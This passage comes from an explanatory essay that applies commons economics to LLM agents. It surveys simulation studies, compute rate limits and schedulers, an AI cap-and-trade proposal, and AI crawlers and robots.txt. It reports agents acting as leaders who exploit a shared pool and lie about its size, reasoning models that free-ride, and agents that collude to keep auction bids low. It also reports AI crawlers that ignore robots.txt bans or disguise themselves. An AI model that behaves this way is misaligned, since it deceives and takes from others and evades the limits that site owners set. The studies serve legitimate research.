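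In the equal version, all four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything left. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool before they choose, and can lie about it.

Across 11 models, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was lower than among equals by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king, and 87% with a king who could lie. Removing the limit on the leader's catch thus reduced survival much more than letting the leader lie. The effect of removing the limit was clearest with GPT-5, where all five groups survived with a boss and none survived with a king.

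Most of these kings were also hurting themselves. In Borah's game, each dollar an agent takes earns it 33 cents, and each dollar left in the pool earns each of the four agents 25 cents. Suppose the pool is full and the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $5 from what it took and $15 from the $60 left, and the pool refills. A king who takes all $75 earns $25, which is $5 more, but loses the $20 it could have earned in every later round. A selfish king should therefore wait until the last round to empty the pool. In a run that Borah describes in detail, a GPT-4o king roughly followed this strategy.

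In a separate test, six of the models chose the sustainable strategy over the quick gain at least 92% of the time, but most of them still emptied the pool when they were king. o4-mini caught every false report in another test, yet all its groups with a lying king collapsed. The other agents could not punish or overrule the king, so knowing the truth gave them little protection.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

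In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four arrangements meant to give even selfish agents a reason to cooperate. They told each agent to maximize its own points and had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play one another in four simple games. None of the games has a stock that regrows.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of these games. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets none. Defecting earns an agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

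A contract can change that. Suppose the agents agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 points instead of 0, which is more than the 1 point for defecting back. Any transfer above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice in both cases.

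A mediator is a program that agents can choose to have play for them. It might cooperate if both agents use it and defect if only one does. An agent that uses it can't be exploited, and if both use it, they get 2 points each.

Repetition encourages cooperation because an agent that defects can lose its partner's cooperation in later rounds. Tewolde and colleagues gave each round an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games averaged five rounds. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates until the agent defects, then defects in every later round. An agent that always cooperates earns 10 points on average, while one that always defects earns about 7, with 3 in the first round and about 4 over the remaining rounds.

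Agents can also use reputation to judge strangers. They change partners every round but can see how each new partner has behaved. In one version of the experiment they see only the partner's own record, and in the other they also see the records of the partner's past opponents, which can show whether a defection was deserved.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation among rational players, but in practice the four mechanisms performed very differently. The table shows agents' earnings on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

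| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The proof shows only that cooperation is possible. Under all these arrangements, defecting can also be rational if everyone else defects, so the agents still have to coordinate on cooperating. A contract makes this easy. Each agent drafted one, the group voted, and a single well-written draft was often sufficient. Once the agents had accepted a contract, cooperating was usually the best choice no matter what the others did. Mediators did slightly worse, mainly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use them.

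Reputation requires much more of the agents, who have to cooperate with strangers at first and then treat partners with good records better than others. In two of the games, most models defected in the first round at least half the time. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. When a partner had just defected, they defected in 80–100% of cases, so early defections could spread from one pair to the next. Information about partners' partners, which in theory should help agents tell a cheat from someone punishing a cheat, lowered cooperation further.

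The results improved when successful models could displace less successful ones. Repetition, mediators and contracts each reached at least 99% of full cooperation after 1,000 steps of this simulated competition. In Willis and colleagues' large groups, however, similar competition spread greed. Competition favors whatever behavior the rules reward, and here they rewarded cooperation.

The contracts had a large advantage over most real ones because the game recorded every action and made every payment automatically. No agent could misreport its actions, as Carlos Rafael did when he reported one kind of fish as another.

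### Punishment by other agents

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested whether agents would themselves pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and decided how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven in one group, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

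In each round the agents could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't. An agent could spend one token to reward another agent with one token or to punish it by taking away three. People who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and nearly all of them ended up in the group with sanctions.

Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason at length before it answers, did about as well as people. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens and joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. Its written explanation was that giving nothing would maximize its payoff where nobody could punish it. But another reasoning model, o3-mini on its medium setting, always chose the group with sanctions and always contributed more than 5 tokens.

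This was in early 2025, and the difference between the two kinds of model may not have lasted. When Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models in one-off games, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest in the group, defected, whether or not it reasoned at length.

The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* also enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished about five times for every three rewards, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so the group loses nothing, while a punishment destroys four tokens. But if agents rarely punish, an agent that gives nothing risks little.

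*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared groups of four agents with and without punishment, using six sizes of the older model Qwen 2.5. In experiments with people, the option to punish raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. In Teo's groups, it lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens at every model size.

Part of the reason may be that the agents didn't always punish those that gave least. At three of the six model sizes, agents that gave more also received more punishment. This happens in some human groups too, often because people take revenge on those who punished them, but Teo's agents showed no sign of revenge. At two of the three sizes, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Agents using the largest model mostly punished those that gave least, but contributions still fell slightly.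 Teo considers the results on targeting unstable. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

These two studies are weak evidence that punishment can't work on LLM agents. Their models are old, and both let each agent decide whom to punish and how much. Neither tested a fixed fine, such as one a fishery charges boats for exceeding their quota. Such a fine depends less on members' judgment because the rule defines the offense in advance.

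### Shared norms and copying

Agents can also agree on a rule without setting a penalty for breaking it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents share a stock that grows logistically, and they aren't told how their actions affect their income. Each round, every agent proposes a rule in plain words, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and the group votes. All the agents are told the winning rule, but each decides whether to follow it. They also see how well others are doing and may copy them.

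Gupta and colleagues removed these features one at a time for three models. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

| What the agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16 |
| See and copy others | 18 |
| Both | about 23 |
| Vote on a rule | 27 |

The study's overall average implies the figure for voting and copying combined. Voting helped, but letting agents copy others added little and may have undone some of the benefit. As in Willis and colleagues' simulation, copying whoever is doing best can spread overfishing.

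The effect of voting depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted about 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models. When the stock grew quickly, groups of smaller models that started with altruistic rules sometimes restrained their catch so much that an agent starved.

Agents in this simulation could also give up some of their own payoff to punish each other. When Gupta and colleagues removed punishment, cooperation soon collapsed, but the agents in that test followed fixed formulas and didn't use a language model.

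### Taxes and quotas

A tax can make users take into account the harm they do to others. In FAO's fishery, the 501st boat earns its owner about $7,000 a year but costs the other boats $47,000 in catch. A tax equal to that loss would keep the boat in port.

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a tax for irrigation in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. Nine households along the river decide each year how many fields to water. Those upstream take water first, and what is left flows into a lake where the households fish. Without a tax, the six households farthest downstream were in debt within ten years. With a tax that rose with the number of fields, all nine could keep both farming and fishing for 100 years.

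Shi and colleagues also had language models play the farmers without a tax. The poorest household always ended up in debt, even when the prompt told the farmers to be altruistic. This doesn't establish that a tax works better than an altruistic prompt, because in the version with a tax, a game-solving program calculated each farmer's best choice. A language model might misjudge the tax as badly as Borah's kings misjudged the value of a full pool.

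None of these experiments gives LLM agents tradable harvest quotas, or even a fixed cap divided into individual shares. The agents that wrote their own laws often limited catches, but a later majority could change those limits, and the game had no market for allowances. Unlike a fisher who leaves an ITQ fishery, an expelled agent has no quota to sell, so an agent facing expulsion has a strong reason to vote no.

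The closest simulation to a cap with shares is another version of Shi and colleagues' river, which uses no language models. A national authority predicts how much water will arrive, calculates how many fields that water can support, and divides the fields equally among the households. It bases its predictions on the average flow over the previous 20 years, and it predicts more water than arrives. Farming eventually collapses even though every household has a fixed share, much as northern cod collapsed under a cap that was too high.

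## Shared compute: rate limits, queues and tradable allowances

Outside simulations, LLM agents already face limits on a shared resource, because the companies that run language models restrict how much computing each customer can use. Agents need far more computing than people who chat with a model. A coding agent calls the model again after opening a file or running a test, and each call includes the growing record of its work. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HIVEMIND* that a session can use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026 (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Token Economics for LLM Agents*).

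Each call an agent makes depends on the answer to the previous one, so one failed call can end a session and waste the work already done. In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started 11 coding agents at once on one account. Three crashed after using about 45,000 tokens each. The service had enough capacity for all 11 agents, and the researchers think starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the crashes.

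Retries can make crowding worse. Suppose 100 agents each send a request to a slow server, and 20 of them give up waiting and send theirs again. If the server is still working on the originals, it now has to process 120 requests to produce 100 useful answers. This slows it down further, so more agents give up waiting and resend their requests.

### A bucket of requests

One common kind of rate limit works like a bucket that refills at a fixed rate. Suppose an account's bucket holds 10 requests and refills at 50 a minute, or one every 1.2 seconds. Each request takes one out, and the service rejects requests while the bucket is empty. In T minutes, the account can send at most

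10 + 50T

After sending no requests for a while, 11 agents on this account could send 10 at once, and an eleventh request would wait 1.2 seconds. Over an hour they could send 3,010, or about 4.6 a minute each. The bucket's size limits bursts, and the refill rate limits long-run use.

A rate limit is a quota, since it gives one account the right to a certain amount of service, but it is usually not tradable. A customer who sends no requests this hour can't transfer the unused ones to someone else and can save only as many as the token bucket holds.

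A rate limit also differs from a catch share because customers' limits can add up to more than the service's capacity. A provider that allows 1,000 accounts 50 requests a minute each has promised 50,000 in total. If customers typically send 10,000 between them, the provider may build capacity for only 20,000. In a fishery, promising more than the cap leads to overfishing. Overpromising makes sense for computing because unused computing time is lost, while uncaught fish can breed.

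### Anthropic's weekly limits

A provider owns its whole service, so it could charge for every token and prevent the overuse that Gordon described. But many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing, even though it may slow down everyone else.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into this problem with its coding agent, Claude Code. Subscribers already had a limit on their use in any five-hour period. In July 2025 the company emailed them to say it would add a weekly limit, which it expected to affect less than 5% of users. In the email, reproduced by Stark Insider (2025), it blamed shared accounts, resold access and customers who ran Claude "24/7 in the background". Tessl quotes the company as saying that one customer had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

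Vonk (2026) explains in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* that the five-hour limit restricts short bursts of use, while the weekly limit restricts sustained use. VentureBeat reports that most customers on the top plan could expect 240–480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, or 24–40 hours with the more powerful Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so a customer could still run one Sonnet agent around the clock, but not several, and not an Opus agent.

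A weekly limit can also create a small rush. Vonk schedules heavy work for just after the reset, when the full allowance is available. If every account reset at the same moment, the rush could resemble the opening of the old halibut season. Anthropic assigns each account a fixed reset time, which spreads out these bursts if the times differ.

The limits changed several times in 2026 as capacity and demand grew. In May, Anthropic secured all the computing capacity of a large SpaceX data center. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped lowering them at peak hours. A week later it temporarily raised the weekly limits by 50% (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). In August it extended the increase but warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. From September 14 it set the weekly limits permanently at 25% above the old standard. The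 company acknowledged that this was a 17% cut from the temporary level (quoted in Reece 2026).

At the end of October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan, now called Ultra, but kept the weekly limit (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). It verifies accounts automatically, using factors such as account and payment history, to guard against fraud and abuse (林, *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, 2026).

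Anthropic can measure its capacity and every account's use much more accurately than a regulator can count fish, so it can adjust limits quickly. But customers have no vote on the limits, and they have to rely on the company's explanation of what is causing any congestion.

### Scheduling one customer's agents

HiveMind, the program that Agyemang and colleagues built after their agents crashed, coordinates agents that belong to the same customer. It sits between them and the model service and lets through only a few requests at a time. While answers arrive quickly, it raises this limit by half a request per step. When answers slow down or a request fails, it halves the limit, so a limit of eight falls to four and needs eight steps of quick answers to recover. Computers use a similar rule to share internet connections.

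HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, after a partly random delay. If ten agents each handled their own retries, they might all try again at once and hit the rate limit a second time.

The researchers tested the program on a simulated service that accepted 50 requests a minute.

| Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 10% |
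| 50 | 100% | 0% |

In a simulation based on the April crash, HiveMind without retries lost 7 of 11 agents, and HiveMind with only its limit on simultaneous requests lost 9. The complete program lost none in that test but 2 in another test of the same scenario, so differences of one or two agents mean little.

The comparison probably overstates HiveMind's advantage, because the simulated agents running without it gave up after an error. Programmers commonly make agents retry on their own, but the experiments didn't include any that did. The researchers also ran HiveMind with real models on local servers, but those servers queued requests without trouble, and no agents failed with or without HiveMind.

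HiveMind can make agents wait because one customer controls them all. When agents have different principals, an agent that slows down may only leave more capacity for the others, so the provider has to do the scheduling.

### Fair shares inside a data center

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* that efficient scheduling can be very unfair. A server can keep in memory the text it has already processed for an agent, so that it doesn't have to process that text again on the agent's next call. But while that agent is running a program, the stored text takes up space that another agent may be waiting for.

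Lee and colleagues score each agent's delay by dividing the time its task takes by the time it would take under equal sharing. If five tasks share one processor equally, a task that needs 10 minutes of processing would take 50 minutes, so one that takes 100 minutes scores 2. In a test with 100 coding agents, keeping text in memory lowered the median score from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile, the score that only the worst-treated 1% exceed, from 6.6 to 10.7.

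Their scheduler, Duru, serves the agents with the highest scores first. It lets in an agent that has fallen behind its fair share even when the memory budget is full. Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, the 99th-percentile score fell by an average of 44.4%, while total output stayed between 92% and 127% of an existing system's. Fairness got worse in one of the 15, where long prompts slowed other agents' answers.

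Duru also outperformed NVIDIA's Dynamo system in a simulated replay of two days of traffic from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. It finished 97.4% of tasks within five times the time they would have taken running alone, compared with 93.4% for Dynamo. It also used fewer chips, an average of 76 compared with 89, so fairness did not have to reduce efficiency.

Duru defines a fair share as an equal division of capacity among tasks. Suppose two users each submit one task. The first task uses a single agent, and the second uses an agent that starts eight helpers. If capacity were divided equally among agents, the second user would get 90%. Under Duru's definition, each user is entitled to half. But a user who submitted nine separate tasks could still claim 90%, so dividing capacity fairly among users also requires knowing who submitted each task.

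### Agents that guess how busy the service is

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested whether LLM agents could share capacity without a scheduler. In their comparison of large and small models, four agents decide each round whether to request one unit from a system that can supply two. They can't communicate, but they see how many agents made requests in recent rounds. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit and the system doesn't overload, or if it stays out and the system does. Otherwise it loses a point.

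The system overloaded in 72.5% of rounds with large models and 53.8% with small ones. Four agents flipping coins would have overloaded it 31.25% of the time. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reasoned alike from the same history and so tended to make requests at the same time.

But the scoring encourages overload. An agent that requests a unit wins if at most one of the other three does the same, while an agent that stays out wins only if all three make requests. If the other three decide by coin flip, requesting wins half the time and staying out wins one time in eight. If all four agents randomized in their own best interest, each would request a unit about 65% of the time, and the system would overload in about 57% of rounds. The small models' overload rate was close to that, so selfishness alone could explain their result.

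The large models did even worse than this. However, the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added, so size may not be the reason. In groups of three with capacity for one, agents assigned a cautious personality overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, and those assigned an optimistic one did so in 89%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and results from groups of three or four are weak evidence about a service with thousands of customers.

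### Reserving, reselling and bidding

Providers already sell different rights to the same machines. Lee and colleagues list plans that guarantee capacity, plans that put a customer's requests ahead of others, and discounted plans for work that can wait. The discount moves flexible work to quieter times without anyone having to guess how busy the service will be.

Guaranteed capacity is the closest of these to a catch share, and customers can sometimes trade it. In 2012 Amazon opened a marketplace where its cloud customers could sell the remaining months of server reservations they no longer needed. The provider has already set this capacity aside, so a sale only changes who uses it.

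Trading ordinary rate limits, by contrast, could overload the service. In the earlier example, 1,000 customers together send 10,000 requests a minute but have permission for 50,000. If they could sell what they don't use, traffic could rise toward 50,000 on a service built for 20,000. A ban on resale therefore protects other customers when a provider has promised more than it can deliver at once. Before allowing trading, the provider would have to reduce the limits until their total fits its capacity.

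A provider can also auction capacity. Amazon began auctioning spare servers in 2009, and customers lost a server when the price rose above their bid. In 2017 Amazon stopped requiring bids and made prices change more gradually.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had LLM agents bid in a simpler auction, where each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to that bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. If each does what is best for itself in a single round, both bid 0.5, and each receives half the capacity for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half, but the net gain rises to 0.9.

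Agents prompted to consider only the current round settled on the higher bids. When the prompt instead explained the benefit of lowering bids together and suggested punishing anyone who took advantage, agents cut their bids and approached the best joint result. This shows they could follow a strategy for keeping prices down, but not that they would have invented it. In larger groups that saw only the total of all bids, the agents behaved erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs.

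Low bids don't change how two identical agents divide the capacity. But when each agent bids 0.1, the provider earns a fifth as much, and the low price makes capacity seem less scarce than it is. A provider that relied on the auction to decide when to expand might build too little.

### What would a cap on compute protect?

Computing capacity doesn't regrow, so a cap on compute can't serve the same purpose as a cap on fishing. If the aim is good service, a limit is needed only when demand exceeds capacity, and a job that runs on idle machines at night does no harm. If the aim is to protect the electricity supply, where a job runs matters as well as when, since data centers may draw on different grids.

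Emissions are more like overfishing, because the damage outlasts the use. Carbon dioxide from a job run at night stays in the air as long as that from a daytime job, so a limit has to cover the yearly total. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of emissions, because a data center that runs on hydropower emits much less than one that runs on coal.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances intended to make AI more energy-efficient, cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. The system would cover running finished models but not training them. Each year, an unspecified "governing body" would issue free allowances to companies that use more than a set amount of computing. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later, and would face harsh penalties for using more computing than their allowances covered.

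Each company would receive

A = O × B × C

allowances. Here O is the amount of computing it does, B is a benchmark for the power that each unit of computing should need, and C is an adjustment that could, for instance, favor clean energy. Suppose two companies each do 1,000 units of computing, and B and C are both 1, so each gets 1,000 allowances. An efficient company that needs only 0.8 allowances per unit can sell 200 to a company that needs 1.2.

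However, the total number of allowances is not fixed. If both companies double their computing, they get twice as many. By Bornstein and Bedi's own definitions, cap-and-trade limits total emissions, while a credit program only rewards companies for beating a baseline and lets the total grow. Their formula works more like a credit program, so it may reward greater efficiency without reducing total emissions. They note that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, while AI's total emissions kept rising with use.

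They do prove that companies would compute less under their system. In their model, a company's errors fall as it uses more computing, x, in proportion to 1/xᵏ, and each unit costs a. The company does best with

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If it can also buy or sell the right to compute at a price b per unit, each unit it uses costs an extra b, so a in the formula becomes a + b. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the best amount falls from 1 to 0.5. A tax of b per unit would have the same effect.

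But the proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, while the formula ties them to how much it computes. Bornstein and Bedi mention the option of basing allowances on a company's average output over two years. A company that exactly matches the benchmark would then use one allowance for an extra unit of computing and get half an allowance back in each of the next two years. It would still gain from using less power per unit, but it would have little reason to compute less. The mackerel countries have a similar incentive to overfish when they expect future quotas to reflect recent catches.

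The governing body could limit the total only by deciding how many allowances to issue before dividing them, as regulators do with a fishing cap. A growing company would then have to buy allowances from others or become more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi want to avoid holding back the leading companies, and they worry that firms would move abroad if they had to pay for allowances. A strict national cap could also drive firms abroad, so it would work better if the countries they might move to adopted it too.

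## Web data: crawlers, robots.txt and paid access

Anyone can request a page from a public website, whereas a company that sells computing knows its customers and can cut them off. Many page requests come from crawlers, which are programs that download pages automatically. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect training data. LLM agents also fetch pages when a user asks a question.

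Publishers' willingness to keep putting new work on open pages can decline for years, as a fish stock can. The text and the servers don't decline this way, because copying doesn't use up the text and a congested server recovers once the crawlers leave.

Publishers fund new articles through ads and subscriptions, so they need readers to visit their sites. If an AI system uses an article to answer a question and the reader never visits the site, the publisher has less money for the next article. Like a fisher who overfishes, the AI company shares that loss with every other company that would have used the next article.

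However, publishers, unlike fish, can refuse access by closing their pages. The harm to a site also depends on how many readers it loses, not on how many copies crawlers make. An archive could copy every article on a news site without reducing the site's visits.

### What publishers get back

Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of more than 20% of web domains, counts how many pages each company's crawlers request for every visitor the company sends to a site. Google requests about five, according to figures that Chowdhury (2026) collects in *terms.txt*. Anthropic requested about 286,000 in January 2025, 38,000 that July and fewer than 2,000 in July 2026. By then OpenAI's figure was in the high hundreds, and the figure for Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, was near 190.

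Suppose a visit earns the site 1 cent. A search engine that requests five pages for each visitor it sends brings in 0.2 cents per page, while an AI company that requests 1,000 pages per visitor brings in 0.001 cents per page.

The ratios may exaggerate the imbalance, because visits from apps often don't show where the visitor came from. Crawling for training data also produces no visits by design, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking these crawlers. But a separate study by the Pew Research Center points in the same direction. In March 2025, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. The two kinds of search may differ in other ways, so Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the whole gap.

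These figures explain why publishers might stop publishing openly, but they don't show that publishers are writing less.

### The load on servers

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots.

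Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centers near its readers. A request for an article that nobody has read recently has to go to a main data center, which costs more. People tend to read the same popular articles, while crawlers also request the rarely read ones. Bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. By those figures, a bot's page view was over three times as likely as a person's to reach a main data center.

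In the comments on the article, a Wikipedia editor objected that Wikimedia was partly to blame. It encourages people who want a lot of text to download it in bulk, but it had offered no public bulk download of media files for over a decade. Mueller replied that bots scrape text too, even though it is available in bulk, and that their operators probably prefer a tool that works on every site.

In March 2026, *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced that Wikimedia would limit how fast programs can request its data, because the load was still unsustainable. Developers who need more can ask the Wikimedia Foundation for a higher limit or use its commercial service.

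Small sites have less capacity to spare. In *Wiki.ros.org now even slower in Europe*, a user of a wiki for robotics software complained that a page had taken 83 seconds to load, up from the usual 2–10. One of the wiki's operators replied that crawlers were requesting a comparison of every version of every page, which puts a heavy load on the server. The crawlers also kept switching internet addresses to get around rate limits. If a server allows each address 60 requests a minute, a crawler with 1,000 addresses can send 60,000. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of other sites that went offline after thousands of download requests.

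The automated share of web traffic depends on which requests are counted. On Cloudflare's network, bots made 35% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). But in June they made 57.5% of the requests for web pages. Their share of all requests is smaller because people's browsers also request all the images and scripts on a page, which many bots skip.

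AI accounts for only part of bot traffic. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) cites an index of more than 5,000 websites where bots recently made 34% of page views. About 29% of those bots were related to AI, which suggests that AI accounts for roughly a tenth of page views. Fetching on behalf of users is growing especially fast. Research reviewed in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) found that it increased more than fifteenfold during 2025.

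### What robots.txt can do

Since 1994, site owners have used a text file called robots.txt to list the pages they don't want crawlers to visit. They can write different rules for different crawlers, for example to ban OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but let Google's crawler read everything. Many also ask crawlers to wait between requests, although the official standard doesn't include this instruction.

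A crawler that waits 30 seconds between pages can fetch 2,880 pages a day, so 100 crawlers that obey the same rule can fetch 288,000. A robots.txt file cannot limit the total, so the crawlers' separate allowances can add up to too much, as the mackerel-fishing countries' quotas did.

Nothing enforces robots.txt. By default, a server sends a page to any program that requests it, and a crawler can identify itself by any name.

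Kim and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt. In early 2025, they used four versions of the file on a busy university website, each for two weeks. On average across types of bot, 62% of requests complied with a 30-second delay, though many bots were already that slow. Only 26% complied with a ban on requesting anything except robots.txt itself. The table shows how well some of the best-known crawlers complied.

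| Crawler | Operator | Requests that obeyed the ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% |

Some of the violations may have come from impostors using another crawler's name. Of the 47 bots, 15 didn't request robots.txt at all while the ban was in place. The results come from a single site, so the exact percentages could differ elsewhere.

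ChatGPT-User fetches pages when a ChatGPT user's question calls for them. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its commitment that this bot would follow robots.txt. In the first half of 2026, the bot reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name, according to TollBit data reported by PPC Land (2026). TollBit sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers, so it benefits from concern about crawlers.

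OpenAI argues that robots.txt rules may not apply when its bot fetches a page because a user asked for it. Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own bots. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since nobody expects a web browser to check robots.txt, but the publisher still loses a reader if an assistant reads the page instead of the user. Anthropic says all its bots follow robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

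Other programs hide what they are. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using unnamed crawlers on sites that had banned its named one. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, a surge of visits to Wikipedia that spring came mostly from bots posing as people. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that some AI browsers look like ordinary Chrome users in a site's records. Compliance figures for named crawlers therefore leave out the programs most likely to break the rules. An unnamed crawler has no local reputation to lose, much like the divers who came to Puerto Peñasco from far away.

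### Closing the open web

Before 2023, hardly any sites had rules against AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that 23% of reputable news sites banned at least one AI crawler in September 2023, and nearly 60% did by May 2025. Only 9% of misinformation sites did.

Bans are less common on the rest of the web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most visited sites banned GPTBot in 2025. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, the figure was 16.8% in November 2026, counting only sites with a readable robots.txt file (AnswerIndex, *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index*, 2026). AnswerIndex had first published 25.2% because it counted sites that denied access to the file as banning every crawler.

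If good sources ban crawlers and bad ones don't, training data could get worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a large public dataset for training language models. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. But the share of educational text did not fall, and bans may not be the only reason for the drop in news.

The bans also affect people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, collects a public archive of the web that researchers use and AI companies train on. Publishers that want to keep their articles out of training data therefore have a reason to ban Common Crawl's bot, and AnswerIndex found that slightly more sites ban it than ban GPTBot. Deck's article also links to a report that more than 340 local news outlets limit the Internet Archive's access to their work. EFF, a digital-rights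 group, argues that scraping isn't a problem in itself if it does no damage, since archivists and scientists depend on it.

AI companies say they are indexing the public web as search engines always have, according to Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (2026). Publishers answer that search engines sent them readers in return. The comparison with search engines is weak for a company that sends publishers one visitor for every thousand pages it crawls. But blocking crawlers can hurt publishers too. PPC Land cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and the lost traffic included human visits.

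### From requests to enforcement

Several newer arrangements go beyond asking crawlers to behave.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who monitors | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | The site or its network provider | Whoever checks the signature | They lose access or verified status |
| Blocking by default | Cloudflare, unless the owner changes the setting | Cloudflare | They can't load the page |
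| Payment per crawl | The site, by setting a price | Cloudflare | They get a bill instead of the page |
| Collective licensing | A group that negotiates for many publishers | The group and its members | They may face a lawsuit |
| terms.txt | The site | The site's own server | They can't load the page |

Websites can catch crawlers that use another crawler's name by verifying who operates them. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator publishes a key on its own website and signs every request with a matching secret key. A crawler falsely calling itself GPTBot could not produce the right signature. The signature identifies the operator but doesn't show how it will use the page. In September 2026 a working group of the internet's main standards body adopted the proposal as a draft.

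A bot can get "Verified" status from Cloudflare if its operator is honest about what it does and doesn't abuse its access. If it breaks the rules, it can lose that status across Cloudflare's whole network. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, call this penalty "a deterrent with teeth", but it won't deter an operator that never wanted to be identified.

Since August 2026, sites with ads on Cloudflare's network have disallowed AI training unless the owner changes the setting (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). On new sites, Cloudflare's default settings now also block agents from pages with ads. Cloudflare reasons that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

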